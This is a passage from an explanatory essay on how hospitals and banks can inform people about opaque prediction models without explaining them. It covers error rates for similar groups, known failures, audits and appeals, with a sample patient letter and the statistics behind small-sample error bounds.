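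### What to tell people instead of a reason

A company that can't explain a prediction can still tell people a good deal about the model:

| Information | Who can use it | Who still lacks an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates for people like them | Patients and passengers deciding whether to rely on the model, managers deciding whether to use it | An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her |
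| Known failures | Doctors and loan officers deciding when to overrule it | Road workers and others who never chose to rely on it |
| Who checked the model, when and how | Managers and auditors | Patients, who can't judge the quality of the checks |
| How to appeal | Applicants and patients | A judge who has to establish what happened |

With invented figures, a hospital could write to a patient:

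*"A computer program read your scan and found no cancer. In tests at three other hospitals, it missed 8 of every 100 cancers in women of your age, and doctors missed 12. It does worse on patients with implants. A university checked this version in March. If you would like a doctor to read your scan too, call this number."*

Someone who knows nothing about neural networks can use this. If she has an implant, she should call. Reimer thinks companies earn more trust by being open about such limits.

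"People like you" is hard to define because the more closely a group resembles the patient, the fewer people it contains. If a model made no mistakes on n people, statisticians can be 95 percent confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/n. That limit is 0.1 percent for 3,000 patients, but 10 percent for 30 patients with implants. An honest letter would say how many people each figure is based on.

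Banks also have records of repayment only for the people they accepted, so they can't give a refused applicant an error rate for people like her. A bank could estimate that rate by lending to a random sample of the people its network rejects. If it lent to 200 of them and 150 repaid, it would know that about three in four of the people it rejects would have repaid. Lending to the whole group might still lose money, but the applicant and the auditor would both learn the error rate, which a SHAP chart doesn't show.

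An appeal is useful only if the person who hears it can overrule the model and considers facts that the model lacked, such as the applicant's new delivery contract. The applicant also needs to know what to dispute. She can't learn that from an error rate, so the bank should still give her a counterfactual explanation and the data it used.

Sometimes even a very accurate model is the wrong choice because people are entitled to know the rules in advance. Boris Babic and others, who think the enthusiasm for explainable AI in health care is overstated, make an exception for such cases. HealthExec quotes their view that it may be right to use an interpretable model and accept some loss of accuracy for the sake of "procedural fairness". A patient who loses her place on a transplant list could reasonably ask for such a model, since she can't tell from a low average error rate whether the hospital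 treated her by the same rules as everyone else.

A judge reviewing one refused loan can't decide the case from the model's error rate. The bank can keep the records she needs even if nobody can explain the score, but it has to start keeping them before the applicant complains.
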